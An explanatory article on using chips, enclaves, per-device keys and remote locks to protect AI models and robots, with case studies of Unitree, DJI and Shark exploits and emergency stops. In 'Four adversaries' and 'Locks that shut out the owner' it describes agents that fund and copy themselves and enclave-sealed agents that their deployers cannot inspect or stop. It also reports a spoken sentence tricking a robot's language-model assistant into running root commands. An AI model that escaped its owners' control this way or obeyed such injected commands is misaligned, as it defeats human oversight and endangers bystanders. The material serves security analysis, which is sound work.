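# Hardware locks and non-copyable resources as protections for AI systems and robots

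## What it means to copy or seize an AI system

An AI system is mostly information: the weights (the numbers a model learned in training), the code that uses them, and the data the system has gathered since. Anyone who can read information can copy it. But to do anything, the system also needs things that only one party can hold or spend at a time, such as a chip, a robot body, electric power or money. Engineers have tried to use these non-copyable resources as locks, so that a stolen model will not run, a stolen robot is useless to the thief, or an agent (a program that pursues tasks with little supervision) cannot spend beyond its limits. Some of these locks are already in ordinary products, while others have only been proposed.

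One example is a household robot with a downloaded skill and a wallet, all of which already exist. The Chinese company PrimeBOT began delivering personal robots in October 2026 at prices from 19,999 yuan (about $3,000), according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. A skill is a package of weights, motion data or code that gives a robot one ability. The robot maker Unitree opened a shop for skills in May 2026, with dancing and boxing among the first offerings, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree opens UniStore platform to accelerate humanoid robot app ecosystem* (2026). Hyunwoo Choo of DigitalToday reported a test in February 2026 in which a robot used a wallet to pay a charging station by itself in USDC, a digital coin that the company Circle issues.

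Suppose a household robot's internal storage holds a learned skill, the model's weights, a map of the home and the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet, which is a secret number that lets its holder sign payments. A thief who copies the storage gets all of these, while the owner still has a working robot and may never find out. The coins are recorded on a ledger, a shared public record that allows each coin to be spent only once, so whichever of the two uses the key first gets the money. A thief who steals the robot itself gets one machine and everything on its storage, with as much time as it takes to read it. The owner loses the robot but can still save the coins by using a backup of the key to move them before the thief does. A thief who takes over the owner's account gets no machine and perhaps no files, but can look through the robot's cameras while it is still in the owner's home.

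Copying an AI system means making a second working instance of a model, agent or skill while the original continues to exist. Seizing one means taking control of an existing system, either by stealing the machine or by taking over its software or accounts. An owner can end a seizure by recovering the machine, changing the password or fixing the security flaw in the server, but nobody can recall a copy. Copying and seizure also require different protections. For example, encrypting a robot's storage makes it harder for a thief to copy the model from it, but doesn't stop an attacker who takes over the robot through its owner's account.

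Private keys blur the distinction between copying and seizing. A key is information, but it controls something that isn't, such as money, so someone can seize the money by copying the key. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) goes further, describing an agent whose neural-network weights are computed from its private key so that a ledger can reject an impostor running other weights. The aim is accountability, since nobody can audit an agent or trust it with funds without being able to tell it from a copy. But anyone who learns the key can also regenerate the network.

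Robot bodies give less protection against copying than one might expect. A stolen skill for Unitree's G1 humanoid needs a G1 to carry it out, but a thief can buy one. The company's founder puts production at 10,000 to 20,000 since May 2024, Global Times reported.

### Four adversaries

A remote attacker works over a network and never touches the machine. Early in 2026, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the token that proved he owned it. The servers accepted that token for nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries, giving him access to their live cameras, microphones and floor plans, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. Each vacuum exchanged messages through its own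 channel on a central server, but the server let a logged-in user subscribe to every channel without breaking any encryption, as Business Standard's *DJI Romo security flaw exposed thousands of homes to remote access* (2026) explains. Azdoufal reported the flaw instead of exploiting it. DJI, which says its own review had found the problem in late January, issued fixes on February 8 and 10.

Insiders and operators have access as part of their job. The American company 1X sells a $20,000 household humanoid called NEO, and when the robot cannot do a chore, an employee wearing a virtual-reality headset can control it remotely and see the home through its cameras, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. The owner has to schedule the session and then admit the operator by voice or phone, and light rings on the robot's head change colour while the operator is connected, according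 to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. These rules are sensible, but they run on software that 1X writes, so they restrain the employee far better than they restrain the company.

A burglar, a repair shop or a second-hand buyer may have physical possession of the machine. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of humanoid security, stress that humanoids work outside secured facilities, where people can walk up to them. They catalogued 39 attacks and 35 defences and scored three robots (Pepper, G1 EDU and Digit) on how well the defences covered the attacks, with results from 39.9% to 79.5%. The scores depend on how the researchers weighted the risks, but such a wide spread suggests that buyers cannot assume a common standard of protection.

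The AI itself can also be the adversary. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, examine AI systems that could pay for and extend their own operation without human involvement, and call them a near-term possibility. To spread, such an agent could easily copy its files, but it would be limited by the chips and money needed to run each copy. An AI can be an adversary without being hostile. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, includes a compromised agent among its adversaries, which covers an ordinary agent tricked by a malicious instruction.

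### Locks that shut out the owner

The adversary depends on who installs the lock. A household wants protection from burglars, but the company that sold the skill wants protection from the household, which holds the machine, has years to examine it, and might want to pass the skill on to a neighbour. A lock that keeps the skill secret from the household also prevents the household from checking what the skill does.

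*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes how an agent can generate its own private key inside an enclave, a part of a processor whose contents stay hidden from the machine's owner, and seal it there. Neither a thief nor the person who deployed the agent can then extract the key, and the deployer also cannot inspect the agent's state or sign in its place. If the agent earns its own money and rents computers through a ledger, its owner's death does not affect its operation. It halts when its wallet is empty and resumes when anybody adds money. The paper is speculative design, built around a fictional inheritance standard dated 2035, but it starts from Spore.fun, a real system launched in 2024 that runs language-model agents with their own wallets on an enclave-secured network.

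The enclave hides a key, but the computer's owner can still turn the computer off. Such an agent survives a shutdown only if its state exists elsewhere and another computer's owner will run it for pay. The loss of control that Hu and Fangting describe therefore comes from the combination of the enclave and the open market in computing.

A designer can give the owner a way to override the agent. *AESP* keeps the private key away from the agent but lets the human owner freeze the agent. Anyone who obtains the owner's credentials can then freeze it too. An override that lets the owner issue new orders is more valuable to a thief, who could use it to impersonate the owner. Without any override, though, the owner has no remedy when the agent goes wrong.

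### The shared tools

Encryption scrambles data so that only the holder of the right key can read it. Many systems use a pair of keys, a public one that anybody may know and a private one. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), the international standard for devices that handle keys, requires that it be infeasible to compute the private key from the public one. A vendor can therefore encrypt a skill with one robot's public key, and only that robot's private key will decrypt it. In a digital signature, the private key produces the signature and the public key checks it, which proves who signed the data and that nobody has altered it since. A robot that checks signatures will reject an altered skill but accept a pirated one, because an exact copy carries the same valid signature.

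Secure key storage keeps the key in a separate component that uses it on request but never releases it. In *AESP*, the agent requests a payment, and a separate module checks the request against the owner's spending rules before signing. If the module cannot parse a request, it sends it for review. The budget counters are kept in storage that the agent cannot write to. An attacker who seizes the agent therefore cannot copy the key, but can still request any payment the rules allow.

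Enclaves, also called trusted execution environments (TEEs), apply the same separation inside a processor. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) gives the example of Turnkey, a service that keeps signing keys for other companies' agents. Signing happens inside the enclave, which also enforces the signing rules, so an attacker who controls the surrounding computer cannot easily get the key if the enclave is sound. Many AI chips lack an enclave. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) compares ten accelerators and lists enclave support for only two, Nvidia's H100 and H200.

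Remote attestation lets someone check what software is running on a machine they cannot see. The chip computes a hash, a short fingerprint of its software, signs it with a key that the manufacturer fixed in the hardware, and sends the signed record. Under the ISO/IEC definition, the record can also cover configuration settings and the state of the chip's fuses. A skill vendor could release the decryption key for a skill only to robots whose record matches approved software. The check depends on the fixed key, called the root of trust, because anyone who extracts it can sign a false record. Approved software also passes the check even if it has a bug.

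A physical unclonable function, or PUF, derives a key from tiny accidental variations in how a chip was manufactured. For example, when a common type of memory called SRAM powers up, these variations determine whether each cell settles to 0 or 1. The resulting pattern differs between chips but is nearly the same each time a given chip powers up, and error correction turns it into a stable key. The chip doesn't need to store the key while the power is off. Clifford and colleagues propose encrypting a model with such a key, and judge that recovering the model without the chip would be infeasible.

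Tamper response automatically erases a device's keys or disables the device when sensors detect that somebody is opening it. Utimaco's *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments* describes top-grade security modules, in which a tamper foil triggers erasure under mechanical or chemical attack. The owner also loses the keys unless there is a backup, which is another copy to guard.

### Rating a lock by what it costs to break

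With enough tools, skill and time an attacker can probably open any enclosure, so engineers ask what the opening would cost. The US standard for cryptographic modules (the devices or programs that hold keys and encrypt or sign with them) puts it in those terms. The main goal, according to NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), better known as FIPS 140-3, is to make any attack cost more than it could pay. The standard has four levels and leaves their details to the 2012 edition of the ISO/IEC standard. A summary by atsec (2019), a testing laboratory, gives these physical requirements:

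| Level | Physical requirement | What an intruder meets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components | No special barrier |
| 2 | Opaque covering and tamper evidence | A seal or coating that shows damage afterwards |
| 3 | Strong enclosure or coating; tamper detection and response on covers and doors | Erasure of the keys on opening a cover |
| 4 | A tamper-detecting envelope around the module; protection against abnormal conditions and induced faults | Erasure of the keys on a breach from any side |

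At Level 2 the owner learns of a break-in after it has happened. From Level 3 the module is supposed to stop the break-in while it is under way. A patient attacker might still drill through a wall that has no sensor, and Level 4 guards against this. Level 4 also covers attacks that don't open the module, such as chilling it or disturbing its power supply until it makes an error the attacker can exploit. NIST's *Revised Draft FIPS 140-3* (2009), a retired draft that explains the levels more fully than the final text, recommends Level 1 for places where guards and procedures outside the module already provide the protection.

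The levels are qualitative and don't estimate how many dollars or hours an attack would take, so a buyer has to weigh the difficulty of an attack against what the attacker would gain. A wallet holding this week's charging money hardly justifies a tamper foil, even if the robot stands in an unguarded home. A key that opens thousands of robots does, so it matters that Unitree's robots shared one. The buyer also has to consider how long a lock must hold. A lock on the wallet key has to hold only until the owner notices the loss and moves the coins, while a lock on a skill has no such deadline because the weights will be as useful to a copier next year as they are today.

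NIST warns that conformance does not by itself make a module secure. A certificate also covers only the module, and protective foil around a chip would not have helped the owners of the DJI vacuums. Certificates can also go out of date. The CMVP is the joint US and Canadian programme that validates modules. Under its schedule, certificates for the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, moved to a historical list after September 21, 2026, and government agencies may keep using those modules only in existing systems.

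### A model must be readable where it runs

All of these tools protect a key well but a model less well. When the household robot starts up, it obtains the key from its secure store or its PUF, decrypts the weights that encode its skill, and loads them into memory. The processor then multiplies the signals from cameras and joints by those weights for as long as the robot moves. Ordinary arithmetic on encrypted weights would yield nonsense, so the readable weights have to exist somewhere in the machine while it works, and whoever controls that place can in principle read them. An attacker doesn't need to learn the key, because the robot applies it on every start.

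Clifford and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In their design, the device stores the model only in locked form and unlocks it during use. They assume an attacker who has the model file but lacks the authorised hardware, and they exclude anyone with physical access to that hardware. They add that none of their mechanisms provides security on its own. For the household robot, their lock works against a thief who copied the storage but offers no guarantee against one who took the body. It also doesn't stop model extraction, an expensive attack in which someone puts many questions to a working model and trains an imitation on the answers.

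Some methods compute without exposing the weights. Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic directly on encrypted numbers, and multi-party computation splits the work among several computers so that none has access to the whole. Clifford and colleagues judged both impractical for wide use in 2024. Programs encoded in quantum states, which are physically impossible to copy, remain theoretical. Enclaves are the option that vendors sell. They reduce the area where the weights can be read from a whole computer to part of a chip, which makes reading them harder but not impossible, as the TEE.fail attack demonstrated.

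The vendor can also keep the weights on its own servers and send the robot only instructions, so the household never holds the model. But the robot stops being useful when the connection drops, and the readable weights sit in a data centre, within reach of its staff and anyone who breaks in.

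## Unitree's robots and the keys they shared

Unitree, the Chinese maker of the G1, became the first humanoid robot company on China's domestic stock market when it listed in Shanghai on August 19, 2026, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reported that security researchers keep choosing its robots mainly because they are available and affordable. Their work has produced an unusually full public record of how the locks on these robots failed and what the company did about it. Because of how researchers choose robots to study, the number of flaws they have found doesn't show that Unitree's robots are less secure than those of a rival nobody has examined.

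### One key for four models

On September 20, 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, an attack that gave anyone within Bluetooth range full control of a Unitree robot. It worked on the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and on the G1 and H1 humanoids. To IEEE Spectrum's knowledge, it was the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid.

The attack abused the procedure for setting up a new robot, in which the owner's phone sends it the name and password of the local Wi-Fi over Bluetooth. These messages had to be encrypted, but every robot had the same key in its firmware (its built-in software), and Makris had published that key in July. To pass as an authorised user, a phone only had to encrypt one fixed word with it. The robot then passed the Wi-Fi name and password, without checking them for commands, to a script running as root, the account with unlimited rights over a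 computer. An attacker could therefore send a command in place of the password, and the robot would run it.

NVD's *CVE-2025-60250* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists the same key for all four models. Anyone who extracted it from a robot dog could also use it on the humanoids. An infected robot had a Bluetooth radio and could carry the key, and Makris and Finisterre warned that it could scan for other Unitree robots nearby and infect them without human help. Their published demonstration only rebooted a robot, but Makris said a real attacker could install a program that steals data and blocks firmware updates.

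The two researchers had contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped answering in July. On September 29, after the disclosure, it said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) lists firmware before 1.4.4 as vulnerable on the humanoids and before 1.1.8 on the dogs, which suggests those versions fixed the vulnerability.

Earlier that year, there were reports of a backdoor in Unitree's older Go1 robot dog. Unitree said hackers had illegally obtained another key, the management key of an outside cloud service, and used it to change data and programs on users' machines, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). The company said its newer models were unaffected.

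### Two layers of encryption on the G1

In the same month as UniPwn, Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, took a G1 apart and studied how it protects its settings files. Unitree encrypts these files twice, and the outer layer uses the same 128-bit key in every G1. A search program found the key in less than 0.02 seconds, which suggests that it followed a simple pattern, since nobody could guess a random key of that length. Anyone with this key can remove the outer layer of encryption from any G1's settings files.

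The inner layer varies with the robot. The software combines the robot's device code, radio code, machine type and version into a starting number called a seed. A generator turns the seed into a stream of numbers, each calculated from the one before, which mask the text of the file. After more than 500 attempts, Mayoral-Vilches had not recovered the formula for the seed or an extra scrambling step. The work was mostly static analysis, the study of a program's files without running it. Attempts to watch the program as it ran also failed, because it blocks debuggers.

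The inner layer seems to have held because its method was secret. Mayoral-Vilches credits its binding to the hardware, which probably overstates the protection that binding gives. The generator works with 32-bit numbers, so it has at most about 4.3 billion possible seeds, and anyone who knew the scrambling step could try them all in minutes on an ordinary computer. The seed is built from identifiers, which are much less secure than a secret locked in a chip, and each file carries some seed material in its header. If every G1 uses the same method, someone who works it out once could attack the inner layer on all of them.

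If each robot had its own random key, generated and kept in protected hardware, an attacker who extracted one key could not have used it on the next robot. The attacker would have had to extract a new key for every robot, whereas a shared key has to be extracted only once. The G1's settings looked like they had per-device protection, but that protection used no per-device secret.

The audit also ran an AI security agent on the robot, and the agent found a private key for Unitree's cloud in a file that every program on the G1 could read. Even so, the audit rates the G1's security B+ and calls it probably the most elaborate seen in a commercial robot. One of its tables lists the robot as having no hard-coded secrets, although the text describes one a few pages earlier.

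### Takeovers by voice and radio

After UniPwn, Unitree said that its robots work offline by default and need the user's permission to connect to the internet, as Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* reported. But a demonstration at GEEKCon, a security event in Shanghai in late 2025, showed that an offline robot can still be hacked. Researchers took over one robot, which then used short-range wireless to infect a second robot that had no network connection, according to OODA Loop's *Single Voice Command Exposes Humanoid Robots to Hijacking and Cascading Attacks*.

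That December, Qu Shipei of the security company Darknavy took over a Unitree humanoid in front of a journalist. After about a minute, the light on its head turned from blue to red and the robot stopped responding to its controller. It then rushed at the journalist on Qu's command, swinging its fist (Qiao, 2025, *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*).

Qu and two colleagues, Xu and Xiao, explained their methods later that month at a hacker congress in Hamburg. The G1's assistant uses a ChatGPT model to turn spoken requests into actions. According to *Skynet Starter Kit*, a single spoken or typed sentence could make the assistant run commands as root. Together with a flaw in Unitree's cloud service, this let the researchers reach any G1 connected to the internet.

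They also found that the radio link between the G1 and its handheld controller had no encryption. The robot recognised its controller mainly by a two-byte value, which has 65,536 possibilities, so the researchers tried values until one worked. According to heise's *39C3*, Unitree told them that it could fix this only in the next generation of hardware, so robots already in use will presumably always have the flaw. They also reported that the password for remote access was often easy to work out from the robot's serial number. Such a password differs on every robot but isn't secret, which is the same mistake as in the inner layer of the settings files.

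### UniBLEed and the server that gave out keys

On August 27, 2026, Olivier Laflamme published UniBLEed, a pair of attacks on the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid for research and teaching. Both give the attacker root access to the computer that controls the motors, camera and speaker. According to Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), Laflamme reproduced the attacks on four robots, and they affect firmware 1.4.5 to 1.5.2. These versions are newer than the ones that apparently fixed UniPwn.

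By then the Wi-Fi setup on the G1 EDU required a key specific to each robot. The robot gave any nearby device an encrypted copy of its key, which only Unitree's cloud server could decrypt. The owner's app sent this copy to the server and received the decrypted key. But the server decrypted keys for anyone with a free Unitree account, without checking that they owned the robot, according to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026), which quotes Laflamme's write-up. The news site Fakti.bg reports that an attacker needed only the robot's serial number, but in Laflamme's account the attacker also had to come within Bluetooth range to collect the encrypted key.

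With the readable key, Laflamme could make the robot join a Wi-Fi hotspot he controlled. He then sent its Bluetooth program more data than it had reserved memory for, which overwrote neighbouring memory and made the robot run his command as root. To do this reliably, he needed the program's location in memory, which he got from the second flaw.

That flaw was in the robot's chat service, which accepts uploaded files and hardly checks their names. An attacker on the same network could use a misleading file name to plant a program in a folder that another service trusted, and the robot would run it as root. *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), a record from Spain's cybersecurity agency INCIBE, adds that the robot stored a fixed key where any program on the robot could read it.

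An intruder with root access can take control of the robot and copy any files that computer can read. Laflamme's list of possible abuses includes spying through the camera, tampering with the onboard AI models and switching off collision detection on a robot that weighs about 90 pounds. A thief could walk the robot off the premises. A compromised G1 could also attack another G1 in Bluetooth range, although Laflamme tested this on only two robots in one room.

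Unitree handled this report much better than the one in 2025. It had since set up a security department, and Laflamme called the collaboration close to ideal. The company added the missing ownership check to its server in July and paid a bounty of $5,000. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains that the check stopped the robot-to-robot attack in the form Laflamme had built. The Bluetooth attack still worked for anyone who had an account linked to the robot or had already obtained its key.

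The flaws in the robot itself took longer to fix. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on September 1, and it reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not checked this.

### Which remedies would have worked

Security engineers have a standard set of measures for connected devices. Each device gets its own random key, held in secure key storage. With secure boot, the processor checks the first program's signature before running it, that program checks the next, and the device won't run anything that lacks the maker's signature. With signed updates, the device checks new firmware the same way before installing it. To prove ownership, the owner's phone holds a private key, and the robot stores the matching public key at first set-up. Before carrying out a command, the robot sends the phone a fresh random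 number and waits for a valid signature on it.

| Flaw | Would these measures have stopped it? |
|---|---|
| Same Bluetooth key in every robot (UniPwn) | Yes, a key per device or proof of ownership |
| Same outer key on all G1 settings files | A key per device would have limited the damage to one robot |
| Remote-access password based on the serial number | Yes, a random key per device |
| Unencrypted controller radio | Yes, a key per device, but only with new radio hardware |
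| Voice assistant tricked into running commands | No |
| Cloud server that decrypted any robot's key (UniBLEed) | Yes, proof of ownership |
| Program planted through the chat service (UniBLEed) | Proof of ownership would have kept out strangers, but the bug would remain |
| Firmware updates that outsiders can alter | Yes, signed updates |

The entry on firmware updates refers to a flaw that the hacker group AHA! disclosed in February 2026. According to AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), Unitree encrypted its update files with key material that an attacker could obtain, so outsiders could alter an update. Encryption was the wrong tool because a robot must contain the key to decrypt an update, and with this kind of encryption the same key also produces new files. A signature avoids this problem because the robot needs only the public key to check it.

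Secure boot would have prevented none of the initial break-ins. Each attack misused genuine Unitree software that was already running and would have passed every start-up check. After a break-in, secure boot can stop a robot from starting with altered system files, which would have made it harder to install the lasting, update-blocking program that Makris described.

Giving each device its own key doesn't help if the server doesn't check which device the key belongs to. Shark's robot vacuums each had their own certificate, a digital identity card with a matching private key. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Shark Vacuum Flaw Could Let Attackers Control Other Vacuums Region-Wide* (2026) describes how a researcher using the name tokay0 opened a vacuum with a screwdriver, found its certificate and key in ordinary files, and used them to send commands to a different vacuum through Shark's cloud. Over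 24 hours, tokay0 counted about 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in one cloud region, and 673,816 of those devices sent replies suggesting that they would run such commands. A protected chip would have kept the key from leaving the vacuum, but an attacker with full control of that vacuum could still have used the chip to log in. SharkNinja fixed the problem in July by changing its servers, not the vacuums.

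The DJI vacuums and the server in UniBLEed failed in much the same way. In all three cases, the company needed to check, for every request, whether the account or device making it had any right to the machine. Such a check costs far less than a new chip, and a company can add it for robots it has already sold.

Published flaws in general show a similar pattern. In December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community launched a database of flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that 897 of the database's 1,134 assessed flaws were open to attack over a network or from nearby, and only 8 required touching the hardware. These figures partly reflect what researchers choose to look for. They also don't show cases like Shark's, where an attacker opens one machine at home to reach others remotely. Protected chips can also have bugs. In December 2026 Anthropic reported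 that its Claude models had found one, now patched, in Caliptra, an open-source design for a security chip.

### Owners who want to open their robots

People who own these robots often have good reasons to get past the locks. "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real," Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum. The G1 in his audit sent a status report to servers in China every 300 seconds, with no way to opt out. The captured messages contained battery readings, joint positions and a list of running programs, and he argues that sound and video could travel the same way. Unitree has said that its robots send only basic data, such as serial numbers and health status, to servers in Singapore or the user's region. Owners cannot easily turn the reports off, because the settings are encrypted and the robot restarts any reporting program they shut down.

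Other owners want abilities that the maker has switched off. The G1 Air, a cheaper version, has software limits that prevent certain complex movements. Unitree hid the code for these limits in a virtual machine, a simulated processor with about 80 instructions of its own, whose only purpose is to make the code hard to read. According to heise, the Darknavy team took two weeks to decode it and remove the limits. The team then taught the robot to punch a test dummy at a code word, so Unitree can fairly argue that some limits protect bystanders. But the company did all this work to keep owners out while leaving the controller radio unencrypted. The researchers concluded that manufacturers like Unitree put protecting their intellectual property ahead of protecting their users.

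Secure boot would have blocked the altered G1 Air software, but it would also block a repair shop's replacement firmware or an owner's attempt to turn off the status reports. It could also slow down the people who find flaws, because they often start by changing the software on a robot they have bought. Leaving everything open has drawbacks too. About 80% of Unitree's robot dogs went to research, education and consumers in 2024, and many shipped with remote login and low-level control switched on to make development easier, the robotics engineer Lin Yipei told Qiao. Carmakers usually turn such functions off in finished products.

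A robot could keep its signature checks but let the owner decide whose signatures it accepts. Many Android phones already let their owners unlock the start-up check, which erases the stored data. A robot could accept its owner's signing key in a similar way, perhaps only after someone presses a button inside the case, so that a remote attacker could not add one. This would also suit the Go2, which ran its users' programs as root without checking whether anyone had altered them, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-27510*. Owners could sign their home-made programs and keep running them, which they could not do if the robot required Unitree's signature.

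Skill vendors would probably refuse to supply an unlocked robot, because its owner could read the weights from memory. Theft is a harder problem, since a thief can press a button inside the case as easily as the owner can. The robot could also require the owner's key, but then only the manufacturer could unlock it if the owner lost the key or a seller never handed it over to the buyer.

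## Emergency stops and machines disabled after theft

When Qu Shipei took over a Unitree humanoid in front of a journalist, the robot stopped responding to its own controller. The people in the room then needed a way to stop the robot, and a better password would no longer have helped. Factories solve this problem with a red emergency-stop button that anybody nearby can press. The owner of a stolen machine cannot reach a button on it, so some manufacturers let an owner or dealer disable the machine remotely.

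### Cutting power without the software

In a hard-wired emergency stop, a small current flows through the button's closed contacts and holds a relay closed. The relay is an electromagnetic switch that carries power to the motors. Pressing the button interrupts the current, so a spring opens the relay and the motors lose power. This doesn't depend on the robot's computer, so the stop works even if the computer has crashed or an attacker has root access to it. A broken wire in the button's circuit also interrupts the current, so the machine stops instead of running with a button that doesn't work.

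The *Product manual* for ABB's IRC5, a controller for industrial robot arms, describes dedicated safety inputs for emergency stops. In the most abrupt kind of stop, the controller immediately cuts power in the drive units, the electronics that feed the motors. But a system parameter determines which kind of stop an input triggers, so the stop still depends partly on software.

A stop button in a phone app only sends a message. The robot has to receive the message, and its software has to obey it. An attacker with root access can make the software ignore it. According to Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency stop procedures*, the RBQ, a four-legged robot, has both a physical stop button on its rear and a stop command in its app. The physical button puts all the joints into high damping, in which they resist movement and accept no commands. How well this protects against an intruder may depend on whether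 separate circuitry or the robot's main computer applies the damping.

Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* defines the emergency stop as a safety function that a single human action starts. The standards class it as a complementary measure because it does not keep people away from the danger. Engineers use separate stop categories to describe what happens to the power as a machine comes to rest. These categories come from two electrical standards, the international IEC 60204-1 and the American NFPA 79. Schneider Electric quotes the definitions of categories 0 and 1.

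| Stop category | Power to the motors | Effect on a standing humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Removed immediately | It falls |
| 1 | Kept on until the machine has stopped, then removed | It can sit or kneel first, if its balance software works |
| 2 | Kept on after the machine has stopped | It stays standing, still under software control |

After a category 0 stop, somebody has to reset the machine before it can run again, according to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*. Restoring power is also dangerous. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes an accident in which a worker tripped a power switch while a colleague was servicing a robot, and the robot's arm struck the colleague's hand. Category 2 is for routine pauses, such as when a person steps into a robot's work area. The robot stays still with its power on while a safety function monitors it for movement,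 and work can resume automatically once the person leaves. This reduces wear and saves time, but an attacker who controlled both the motors and the monitoring could make the robot move again.

### Humanoids fall when the power goes

Cutting the power to a robot arm bolted to the floor usually makes it safe, but a humanoid needs its motors to stay upright. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, an article from the robotics industry, warns that cutting the power to a 150-pound humanoid may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. The robot could fall on someone trying to get away from it.

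A humanoid's emergency stop has to run a program, called a fallback controller, that keeps the robot balanced while bringing it to a safe resting position. No such program works from every posture, since a robot in the middle of a long stride may be about to fall anyway. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) considers the probability that a robot using one fixed fallback controller will get from its present state to a safe position without first falling. The researchers trained a neural network in simulation to estimate this probability, then ran it on a real Unitree G1. The robot can make the estimate while it works, before anyone presses the button.

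*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) also covers cases where the robot cannot stop safely. Its system learns to stop and to make two separate estimates of whether stopping will succeed. If both are favourable, the robot tries to stop on its feet. Otherwise, it damps its joints to fall in a more controlled way. The estimates depend on the robot's current state, not its task, so the same system works across tasks without retraining.

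Such methods should prevent some injuries, but they make the stop button depend on learned software again. An intruder with root access to the motor computer, which Olivier Laflamme obtained on the G1 EDU, might be able to replace the stopping program or feed it false readings. A designer could limit the damage with a separate timer that cuts the power a few seconds after someone presses the button, whatever the software does. The robot might still fall, but the intruder could not keep it moving. Surve and colleagues similarly recommend hard limits at the control level of a humanoid in addition to software protections.

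Safety standards don't yet fully cover robots that need power to stay balanced. In September 2025 a study group at the engineering association IEEE (2025) reported that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or stable without power. BSI, the British standards body, lists the gaps in a published proposal. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, the one for industrial robots doesn't address the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't apply in factories.

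A draft standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill these gaps. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, so national standards bodies still had to hold a wider vote before publication. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". But it applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't cover a humanoid in a home. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control.

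### The farm machines from Melitopol

An emergency stop has no password, because anyone in danger must be able to use it. It is useless against theft because the thief can reset it. The best-known case of a lock that the owner, or someone acting for the owner, could operate remotely involves farm machinery.

Russian troops occupied the Ukrainian city of Melitopol in early March 2022. Over the following weeks they emptied a John Deere dealership called Agrotek, starting with two combine harvesters, a tractor and a seeder. They took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million, according to a CNN report that CTV News republished. The harvesters cost $300,000 each. The troops moved some machines to a nearby village and others more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where GPS equipment tracked them as far as the village of Zakhan Yurt.

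The harvesters wouldn't start when the thieves tried to use them in Chechnya. According to the trade magazine Farm Equipment (2022), the dealership had disabled them remotely. The account comes from one unnamed contact in Melitopol, and CNN didn't explain how the lock worked or whether it also covered the machines that had stayed near the city.

The lock prevented the thieves from using the harvesters but did not return them to their owner. CNN's contact said the machines were sitting at a farm near Grozny and the thieves had apparently found consultants in Russia to try to bypass the protection. The thieves could also sell the harvesters for parts, since an engine or a set of tyres is worth money without the locked electronics. Manufacturers can reduce this value by designing parts that won't work in another machine, but that also hurts farmers who buy used parts for repairs.

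Three months later, a researcher known as Sick Codes demonstrated a jailbreak of John Deere electronics at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. A jailbreak gives the user root access to a locked device. This one worked on two of the company's displays, the 2630 and 4240, and let him take control of several tractor models through them, according to Farm Equipment's *6 Things Dealers Need to Know* (2022). It required having the machine and enough time to modify the displays' circuit boards. As part of the demonstration, he ran a farm-themed version of the video game Doom on one display.

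John Deere replied that Sick Codes had needed invasive physical access (WIRED, 2022). This is a fair answer for a farmer worried about remote hackers, but the thieves in Chechnya had that kind of access. Sick Codes doubted that the company could fully fix the flaws without encrypting the displays' entire storage, a major redesign that existing tractors would probably never get. He did not try his method on a remotely locked machine, so the demonstration doesn't establish that the stolen harvesters could have been started.

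A stolen household robot would also still have its owner's files in storage. Unless the files are encrypted, a thief can copy them even if the robot's movement has been permanently disabled.

A remote lock also works only if the machine receives the command, so a thief who removes or shields the antenna before the owner notices the theft may keep the machine working. A manufacturer could instead require the machine to obtain fresh permission every few days, as some proposals for AI chips would do. A stolen machine without a signal would then eventually stop, but so would a farmer's own harvester in a valley with no mobile coverage.

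### Permissive action links

Designers of nuclear weapons had to plan for a thief who holds the weapon and can cut off all communication with it, so they kept the weapon locked by default. A permissive action link (PAL) prevents anyone from arming or launching a weapon until they enter the right code, according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters. Blocking the radio does not help the thief, because the weapon is already locked.

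The United States began to develop locks for its nuclear weapons around 1960, partly because it kept nuclear bombs on allied aircraft in Europe. In some cases, a single American sentry was all that prevented a foreign pilot from using one. The locks therefore had to stop people with military training and physical access, including allies and American officers acting without orders.

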